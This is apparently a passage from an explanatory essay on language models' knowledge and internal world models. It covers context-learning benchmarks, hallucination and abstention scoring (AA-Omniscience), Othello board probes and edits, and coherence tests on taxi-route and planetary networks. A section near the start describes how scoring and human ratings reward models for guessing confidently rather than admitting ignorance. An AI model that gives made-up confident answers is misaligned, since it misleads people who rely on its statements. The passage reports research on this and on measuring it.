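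In one task, the supplied text is the software manual for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusty wind and demands a function to bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the manual contains no such function. But the alternative procedure it offered left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't specify the drone or its destination. The answer met two of the four criteria.

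Of GPT-5.1's failed answers on CL-bench, 55% ignored something in the material, 62% misapplied something and 35% broke a formatting instruction; many did more than one. The better models tended to ignore less, but all ten misapplied material about equally often. The benchmark combines material that contradicts a model's stored knowledge with material that only adds to it, so these figures don't measure how often a model relied on an old fact instead of a new one.

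Unstated conditions, which caused the trouble in the car wash question, explain little of this. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), a follow-up on CL-bench, traced 95.5% of the items in its task specifications to something in the task or its material, and 71.6% to an explicit statement. It also tested twelve methods for helping models learn from context, which gave only limited gains over supplying the full text.

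GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of tasks that involved applying explicit legal and regulatory provisions, but only 16.8% of those that required finding a pattern in observational data. All the models Dou and colleagues checked did worse as the input grew longer. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%, but it made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 on several kinds of task and sometimes lowered its score.

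A document may also teach its rules through pictures. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) gives a model teaching materials such as screenshots, manuals and videos, followed by a new case. The prompt specifies the kind of output but not the rule, so the model has to work out the rule from the materials.

### When neither source has the answer

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of the mountain hut's first warden, and neither the prompt nor the training data contains it. The best reply is "I don't know", but language models often make up a plausible date. Researchers call such confident falsehoods *hallucinations*.

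Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing reward guessing. A language model can learn from general patterns that "the warden were born" is bad grammar, but it can't learn from them whether the warden was born on 3 May or 4 May, so a true sentence about the date looks much like a false one. They argue that if a model can't tell such statements apart, statistical pressure during pre-training will lead it to produce false ones.

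Later training could teach models to hold back, but most tests give them a reason not to. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* on average, and declining is worth nothing. Even a 1% chance makes guessing the better policy. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points. The expected score for guessing becomes:

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

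The expected score from answering is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is more than 75% likely. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of the main benchmarks to change their scoring, since adding a few hallucination tests would leave the main incentive in place.

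Human preferences may have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a convincing made-up answer can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the right answer to every possible input. But in that proof, hallucination means any output other than the right answer, so it leaves open whether a model could avoid false statements by declining to answer.

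To decline to answer at the right times, a model needs some signal of what it knows. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one with *sparse autoencoders*, small additional networks that break down a model's internal state into a few components from a large learned set. Some components indicated whether the model recognised a name, such as an athlete's or a film's, as one it could recall facts about.

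The researchers had trained the autoencoders on a base model, but altering the same components in the chat version changed whether it refused to answer. They suggest that fine-tuning made use of a signal already in the base model. The components also interfered with attention heads that normally carry facts about the named person or thing to the end of the text. The signal therefore affects the model's behaviour, but it is rather coarse, because a model may recognise a famous athlete without having learned where she went to school.

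### How AA-Omniscience tests abstention

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. Models have to answer questions about specialised facts in fields such as law, health and software without documents or search tools. In the prompt, they are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

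Another model then sorts each response into one of four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* as the numbers of responses in these groups (*p* is no longer a probability), the hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

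Correct answers don't appear in the formula at all. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. It means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, and otherwise gave a partial answer or declined. The test's overall score, which runs from −100 to 100, does include correct answers:

score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

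In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at high effort got 39% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest overall score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones. The version that Artificial Analysis now uses has 3,000 questions. Scores are nevertheless much higher than a year earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the October results for three leading models. The shares of all questions in this table are approximate, because some of them follow from the published scores and rates:

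| October 2026 | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 got the most questions right of the three, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A researcher who checks every answer might choose Claude, while someone relying on the answers unchecked would probably be better off with Carbon.

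OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50% in October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. All three models ran at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, after Claude Fable 5.2, so answering more questions correctly evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing at the rest.

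### Caution or knowledge of limits?

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model represents what it knows. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. A model that could answer 60% of questions correctly but declined 90% of all questions at random would get 6% right and 4% wrong, for a rate of 4/94, or about 4%. This matches Gemini 4 Argon's rate, even though the model's refusals would not depend on whether it could answer the question.

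Argon's other results rule out such a crude habit. Leaving aside partial answers, it was right on about 96% of the questions it answered. If it had chosen those questions at random, it should have been able to get about 96% of the whole test right by answering every question, but the most accurate model listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1, got 68%. So whatever makes Argon decline must be closely related to whether it knows the answer.

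OpenAI's models also appear to hallucinate less for reasons beyond greater caution. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. Indiscriminate caution would have reduced the number of correct answers too. But the newer model may have learned enough new facts to make up for correct answers lost to unnecessary refusals.

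Even well-chosen refusals could come from a shortcut. A model might learn that it usually gets questions about obscure court cases wrong and decline all of them, including the few it could answer. It would then know something useful about its limits, but only for whole topics. The over-cautious answers in the paired car wash tests show that a model can learn when caution usually helps without recognizing whether the reason for caution applies in a given case.

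A better test would measure how selectively a model declines by asking every question twice, once with permission to decline and once with an instruction to give a best guess. Selectivity would be the share of questions it declined among those it would have got wrong, minus the share it declined among those it could answer, so declining indiscriminately would not raise the score. AA-Omniscience can't provide this figure because it doesn't collect a model's best guesses on the questions it declines.

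It also tests only one kind of limit. Jackson and colleagues removed or rewrote ambiguous questions, so "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A user who asks the original question needs a model that can detect the missing court and date, which is a different skill from detecting that it can't recall the case.

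## Looking for a model of the world inside a network

Answers and refusals are indirect evidence of what a model represents. Researchers can also search for a representation of the situation inside the network, but they need a strict definition of what counts as one, because a powerful enough probe will find something in almost any network.

### A definition that experiments can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a definition for state models, the kind that record how things currently stand. They describe a network's work as a chain of functions:

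*W* —α→ *X* —*f*₁→ *Z* —*f*₂→ *Y*

*W* is the world, *X* the input, *Z* the network's internal activity at some layer and *Y* the output. In the mountain hut example, α is somebody writing a description of the hut, *f*₁ is the first part of the network's processing, and *f*₂ is the rest, which produces the answer.

The network contains a model *M* if there is a function φ from the world to *M*, and a probe *g* from the internal activity to *M*, such that for every state of the world *w*:

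φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

If *M* is the air pressure, φ is the act of reading a barometer in the hut. The equation requires the barometer reading to match what the probe reads from the network after the network has processed the description. Real networks satisfy this only approximately.

Both φ and *g* have to be simple. Otherwise *g* could find the altitude in the network's record of the text and apply Snyder's formula, and the probe would deserve the credit for working out the pressure. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions to exclude trivial cases:

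- The model must be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. If every description states the pressure, finding it in the internal activity shows only that the network hasn't lost it.
- It must be *emergent*, meaning that no equally simple function could read it from the output. A network trained to report air pressure has to represent air pressure somewhere.
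- It must be *causal*, meaning that it determines at least some aspect of the output, such as the boiling point that the answer gives.

The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Texts about Bergen probably mention Oslo, fjords and rain more often than texts about Seville do, so a table of how often words occur near each other already places Bergen closer to Oslo than Seville is. Simple compressions of such tables do nearly as well as GloVe, a well-known method for representing words as lists of numbers, on tasks like matching countries with capitals. A map of Europe inside a network may therefore be little more than a summary of these counts. The condition strictly concerns the input, and a prompt that only names Bergen contains no counts. But if the counts in the training text already contain a rough map, the network may not have needed to infer much geography to acquire one.

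A model can also meet the definition in some situations and not in others. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a *local world model* and define it by replacing *W* with a subset *W*′. Their example comes from a 2021 study of a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a small artificial domain. The model's internal activity tracked the results of those actions, but nobody had evidence that it did the same with other text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

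A network's representation of a situation may depend on unstated conditions, just as its knowledge does. Suppose a language model represents air pressure when it reads mountaineering memoirs but not when it reads recipes. A probe tested only on memoirs would succeed, but the model would still give the wrong advice to a cook at high altitude whose potatoes stay hard. A probe result therefore means little unless we know the range of situations in which the probe was tested.

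### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known search for a state model used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so the current board depends on the whole history of the game.

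In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a small network to predict the next move. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5". Nothing in the input specified that the game had a board and two colours, or that C4 is next to B4. The network's top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

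Memorising games can't explain this. The researchers trained another network on games that didn't open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, then tested it on games that did. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of that activity, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes, which add a layer to the probe itself, were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer.

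In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell explains why this result alone didn't impress her. The network's activity might contain only a compressed list of the moves, and a nonlinear probe could have learned to compute the board from that list. The same type of probe failed on an untrained network, with an error rate of about 26%, so it couldn't compute the board from just any record of the moves. But a trained network might store the moves in a form that makes the board easier to compute.

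The researchers therefore edited the network's representation of the board. They chose a disc in an unfinished game, say a white one on E6, and adjusted the network's internal activity in small steps until the probe read E6 as black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer because the network tended to undo it. If the network uses this representation to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal with a black disc on E6.

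The researchers scored each edit by taking as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board. Each illegal move among those predictions counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from them. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have appeared in the training data.

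Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same network did represent the board linearly. Their probes classified each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the current player, instead of as black or white. Linear probes got about 75% of squares right when trained on colour and up to 99.6% when trained on ownership.

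The difference arises because a linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and a disc's colour depends on a product. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and the current player is +1 for black and −1 for white, then multiplying the two numbers gives the disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of the two numbers gives their product. The researchers had been looking for the colours that a human spectator sees, but the network encoded discs as "mine" or "yours", which suits a game with the same rules for both sides.

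The linear code also made editing much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues just added the list of numbers for "mine" on that square to the activity at every layer. They could erase discs in the same way:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour by gradual adjustment | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game could produce | 2.59 | 0.06 |
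| Change a disc's colour by addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |

A simple program could get part of the board from the list of moves by giving each disc the colour of the player who placed it and ignoring all later flips, so the probe's accuracy might reflect information already in the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used this program as a baseline and found that the linear probe recovered 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Most of what the probe reads beyond the baseline therefore reflects the flips.

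*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) reports that Yuan and Søgaard published a replication of the finding in 2025 that covered several architectures and training set-ups.

### What the edits prove

The edits show that the network uses its board representation, unlike the grid maps in some language models, which seem to go unused. After the edits, the predictions changed to the ones that the edited board would allow, even on impossible boards. This is better evidence than worse answers alone would be, because tampering with a network's activity often makes its answers worse, whatever the altered part represents.

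But the network may not rely on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the correct board and the correct legal moves first became readable. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the network may have a simpler way to find them. Edits still worked in late positions, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use the board as well.

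The experiment also concerns only the current position. It doesn't test whether the network could work out the board after a proposed move, which would take a dynamics model.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it in prediction, but argues that wider conclusions need separate support. One example it gives is from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who cited the Othello work as support for the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". That conclusion is much broader than the evidence, which comes from a network trained only on lists of squares on one board, all from games with the same rules.

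### A bag of rules of thumb?

A working edit does not show how the network computes the board. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, suggested that it uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, rather than a compact general procedure.

One rule they found applies when a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The network then shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. Other units respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

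Lin and colleagues also looked at how the network computes the legal moves from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, such as two of the opponent's discs in a row with one's own disc at the far end. For about 75% of these patterns, they found a unit in the middle layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly, either alone or together with other patterns that make the same move legal.

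*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search. Short rules about the board predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer fairly well. The researchers then switched off the units tied to a particular pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of those where a different pattern did. The rules are therefore partly responsible for the predictions, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways to find it. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) reports what may be mild evidence against the idea that individual units carry out such rules.

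Mitchell compares such a collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions. The scheme was mostly accurate but clumsy and hard to adapt. She doubts, for instance, that the Othello network's rules would transfer to a 10-by-10 board. They probably wouldn't, but this test would be hard for any version of the network because it has no symbols for the extra squares.

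Readers of Lin and colleagues' post replied that any fast parallel computation looks like a bag of rules when its internal steps are examined. An ordinary program that checks for legal moves also runs through a long series of local checks. Working out the board move by move can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't reuse the finished board from the previous move, because that board becomes available only at a late layer, after the computation that needs it. Many approximate rules working in parallel may be close to the best that such a network can do.

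I think the two kinds of rule should be judged differently, because only one is really a rule of thumb.

A complete list of the patterns that make a move legal is the exact rule of the game, written out case by case. The edits on impossible boards suggest that the network's method for finding legal moves from the board also works on positions it was not trained on. The rules for working out the board from the moves, such as the one about A4, are approximate, and editing the board after it has been computed bypasses them.

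The network gets less reliable as the board fills up. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves. The total stayed small for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58. A short conventional program would never give any probability to an illegal move. Lin and colleagues suggested checking whether the errors come from rare positions where the approximate rules work badly.

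Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. This is less surprising than finding the board, since the network's output already separates the two, so legality fails the "emergent" condition. More interestingly, the probes could also identify why a move was illegal, such as the square being occupied or the move trapping nothing. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the network uses this information.

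### Two sets of rules in one network

A network trained only on ordinary Othello does not have to infer which rules apply. To study networks that do, Chawla and colleagues trained them on mixtures of two games. In one mixture, half the games were ordinary Othello and half followed a variant in which only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line change colour. The same list of moves can then produce two different boards, and the input does not indicate which game it comes from.

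The network represented both boards in largely the same way. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probes. The network also contained a separate estimate of which game it was in, and this could be read from the fifth of its eight layers onward.

To test whether the network used this estimate, the researchers took openings legal in both games and measured the probability it assigned to next moves that only one game allowed. Moves legal in ordinary Othello received 48% of this probability. Pushing the estimate towards ordinary Othello raised their share to 68%, and pushing it towards the variant cut it to 1%. The same intervention on a comparable attention head had no effect. In this small network, then, a representation of the situation helps determine which knowledge the network applies.

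The result was less encouraging when ordinary Othello was mixed with a very different variant, in which trapped discs disappear and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. Games of this variant soon stop resembling ordinary Othello. Out of 20 million random ones, the researchers expected only about 19 to be compatible with both sets of rules after ten moves. When the network received one of these rare sequences, the probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with only 67%, so the network had in effect treated the sequence as ordinary Othello.

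That is the best guess given the training data, but it would be wrong for anyone playing the variant. The variant's neglected board was still partly recoverable, since pushing the second layer's activity towards the variant raised the accuracy for that board to 77%.

### Maps and dates in language models

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal activity of large language models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept the finding but say that more work is needed to show that these maps are learned, in the sense they give the word.

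Later research partly supports that caution. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the shapes of such maps to regularities in how words occur together. Recurring times such as months form a ring, historical dates form a curve, and places form a curved sheet. These shapes appear in large language models and even in simple word embeddings, for which the paper proves its results. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) also recovered approximate dates and coordinates from models that turn text into lists of numbers. A model could form the ring or the sheet without elaborate reasoning about the world, though these shapes could still be useful to it.

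The evidence that models use their maps is weaker than the evidence for Othello. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment that shifted a model's internal activity for a city, such as Tokyo, away from the city's true coordinates. The model then got much worse at naming the country. This suggests that the map matters, but only by showing that disrupting it impairs the model. A test like the Othello edits would move Tokyo to Madrid's coordinates and check whether the model then places it in Spain.

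*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to this standard for the relative positions of objects. The researchers identified directions in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to directions in space, then shifted the activity along them to change the model's answer. Out of 100 attempts for each relation, this worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front" and only 5 times for "behind". They made the change at the last position in the text, where the activity may already encode the word the model is about to produce, so some of the successes may not involve a model of space.

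*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) is more pessimistic. Its probes could read spatial information from the middle layers of language models, but they explained at most 40% of the variation, and different spatial tasks shared little of the representation. The paper concludes that the information is only weakly integrated into the models' decisions. Part of its evidence is that the information fades sharply in the final layers, but fading alone doesn't show that the information goes unused. The Othello board also becomes harder to read in the last layer, where the nonlinear probe's error rate rises from 1.7% to 4.6%, yet the edits leave little doubt that the network uses it.

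## Testing whether predictions rest on one coherent model

With a probe, researchers can find only what they think to look for. They can also ignore a network's internal activity and check whether its answers fit together, as they should if they all come from one model of the world. A high count of predictions that the rules allow can be badly misleading, even though counting them is the obvious check.

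*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only rule is that a full column can't take another disc. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

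Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the rules if it accepts exactly the legal next moves in every position. But a network that is right 99% of the time may have recovered almost all of the rules or, like the random program, none of them.

### Two tests in a town with eight corners

A better test comes from the theory of finite automata, which are systems with finitely many states and a fixed rule for which state follows each move. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s, for any two states of the simplest automaton for a set of rules, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so checking one move at a time can miss the difference.

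Take a town with two parallel streets and a cross street at every corner:

| | West | | | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North street | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| South street | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

At corners 2 and 3, a driver can go west, east or south. A network that mixed up these corners would still predict a legal next turn at both. Eight two-turn routes start from each corner, and seven of them are the same for both. Only "east, east" is possible from corner 2 but not from corner 3.

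The *distinction* test gives the network a route to each corner and compares which continuations it accepts. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above some threshold, such as 1%. Suppose it accepts both "east, east" and "south, west" after the route to corner 2 but rejects both after the route to corner 3. Rejecting "east, east" is correct, but "south, west" is legal from both corners. Counting only two-turn continuations, the network's *recall* is 1/1 because it finds the one real difference between the corners, and its *precision* is 1/2 because only one of the two differences it draws is real.

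The *compression* test uses two routes to the same place. From corner 1, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to corner 6, so the network should accept the same continuations after either. If it accepts "east, east" after only one route, it is treating one corner as two places and scores 0 for that pair. A network that accepted every continuation after every route would pass the compression test but have a distinction recall of 0.

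### The taxi study

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on directions through Manhattan. They computed routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, using a dataset of real taxi rides. Each training example contained the start, the destination and the turns in between, but not the map. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from "noisy" shortest routes that imitated changing traffic, and some from random walks.

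By the usual measures, all three kinds did very well. Nearly 100% of their first-choice turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
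| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program started with the correct intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. This map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate was much closer to the real one.

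Then they forced the networks to take detours. When random legal turns replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's choices, its share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network was much more robust. Its trips were valid 97% of the time when half the turns were random and 74% when three-quarters were. When three-quarters of the turns were instead replaced with the ones it ranked lowest, 51% of its trips were valid.

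Random training data also helped in Othello. A network trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests that random games expose a network to bad moves that champions would never make.

### A wrong map, or a lost driver?

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue that the random-walk network had an accurate map but took wrong turns when it lost track of the taxi's position. They found the map by examining the network's internal activity, from which they could detect the taxi's presence at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. To check whether the network used this information, they changed the taxi's encoded position to another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200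 cases, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from there, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

The network stores its intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the current intersection weakens, another can replace it. This happened mostly on long, difficult rides. In ordinary rides, the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination in 0.1% of states, compared with 5.4% in a test that imitated the map-drawing experiment.

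Beckmann and colleagues also explain the poor compression score. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place, and 94 failed the test. In every pair, the network's activity showed the correct intersection after both routes. The failures arose later, when the continuations took the network into unfamiliar conditions.

A network that knows the map could still make mistakes because it loses its place, which is a strong objection to inferring its map from its mistakes. Vafa and colleagues' comparison with random errors makes isolated slips an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out this one. Losing its place may not explain all the mistakes, though. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours only from 63% to 72%. The remaining failures could be due to an imperfect repair or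 some other fault.

The original conclusion is better supported for the other networks. Beckmann and colleagues could recover the exact set of legal turns for only 18% of intersections in a network trained on shortest routes and 22% in one trained on noisy shortest routes, compared with 99% in one trained on random walks. Neither of the shortest-route networks could handle the team's detours.

Changing the training objective may help too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi benchmark for networks that also learn to predict their own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two smaller networks, the same method gave a smaller gain, from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training networks to predict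 several turns at once improved compression but slightly reduced distinction precision, presumably because a network that merges more routes will sometimes merge the wrong ones.

All these scores depend on the chosen probability threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a stricter standard that doesn't need a threshold. A network is *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, and the tester searches for sequences that lead it to choose an illegal one.

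### What a network assumes when it has little data

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took another approach by retraining a network on a new task with very few examples. A few examples never determine the answers in all other cases, so any learner must fill the gaps with assumptions, known as its *inductive bias*. If a network has learned a model of the world, its assumptions should follow that model.

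Suppose someone gives each corner of the small town a random label, 0 or 1, and retrains the network to output the label of the corner where a route ends. In the training examples, "east, south" has the label 1. A network that ties labels to corners will also output 1 for "south, east", which ends at the same corner, even though the examples didn't include the label for that route.

The *inductive bias probe* repeats this with many small datasets. It uses two measures, one for respecting states and one for distinguishing them:

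R-IB = E[ 1(*m*(*x*ᵢ) = *m*(*x*ⱼ)) | φ(*x*ᵢ) = φ(*x*ⱼ) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(*m*(*x*ᵢ) = *m*(*x*ⱼ)) | φ(*x*ᵢ) ≠ φ(*x*ⱼ) ]

Here φ(*x*) is the true state that input *x* leads to, and *m*(*x*) is the retrained network's answer. The function 1(…) equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they don't, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often the answers agree for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures how often they differ for inputs that don't. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always gives the same answer gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

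### Planets and forces

The best-known use of the probe concerns planetary motion. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions very well by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws later explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's laws didn't cover, such as the path of a cannonball.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the bodies over time. When the network predicted a planet's position 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

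By Newton's laws, a planet's future path depends on the masses and on its position and velocity relative to its star. The researchers created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities and retrained a copy of the network on each. Since the quantities vary continuously, they measured how well the network's answer for one orbit predicted its answer for another, and compared the result with that of a simple model given the true quantities. The network often treated very different states as similar and very similar states as different.

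They then retrained it to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of points in our solar system, and the predicted forces were poor. For a larger set of simulated systems, they ran a computer search for the formula that best fitted the predicted strength of the force. Newton's law is:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For five samples of the network's predictions, the search returned five meaningless formulas, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). When a simple model with access to the true state made the predictions, the search found Newton's law all five times.

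The network's predictions clearly didn't follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues go further and say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which they call a galaxy. But the samples were random selections from one test set, and the same retrained network made all the predictions. The five formulas may therefore differ only because no short formula fitted well.

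### Lines and boards

The researchers also tested networks on a much simpler world, a line of two to five positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares this world to a row of lily pads, with a frog that hops along it and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". The networks get only the calls. Their probe scores were good for two or three positions but fell as the line got longer.

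These are some of the scores for five positions and for Othello. A transformer is the attention-based design behind most language models, while an LSTM is an older design that updates a running memory at each step:

| | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
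| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training on Othello did not raise the transformer's R-IB, and it lowered its D-IB. This is odd because editing experiments give evidence that such networks use an internal board. One explanation is that the trained network tends to group boards by their legal next moves. Its D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers retrained a network to output the whole board, the incorrect boards it produced often had the same legal moves as the correct ones.

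A network can give similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns and still have an accurate map, as the random-walk taxi network does. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this grouping even protects the network, since mistaking one such intersection for another does no immediate harm.

The Othello scores are also doubtful measures of what a network can carry over to new tasks. When asked whether black or white had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Vafa and colleagues report a strong correlation between probe scores and success at tasks like this, but they don't give its sign. Their published scores give a negative correlation with accuracy for all three tasks, so networks with better combined scores tended to do worse. One extreme score contributes heavily to this, but the correlation is still negative among the five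 trained networks alone.

### General-purpose language models

Most of these networks are small and learned from one kind of data, so they may be a poor guide to large models trained on much of the world's text. Both studies included some tests of general models, but neither could include the full set.

A 2024 study used puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Two sets of clues that leave the same seatings possible should allow the same further clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating, but it scored only 0.21 for compression, which measures how often a model treats such sets alike. It scored 0.56 for distinction recall, the share it identified of the further clues that one set allows and another rules out.

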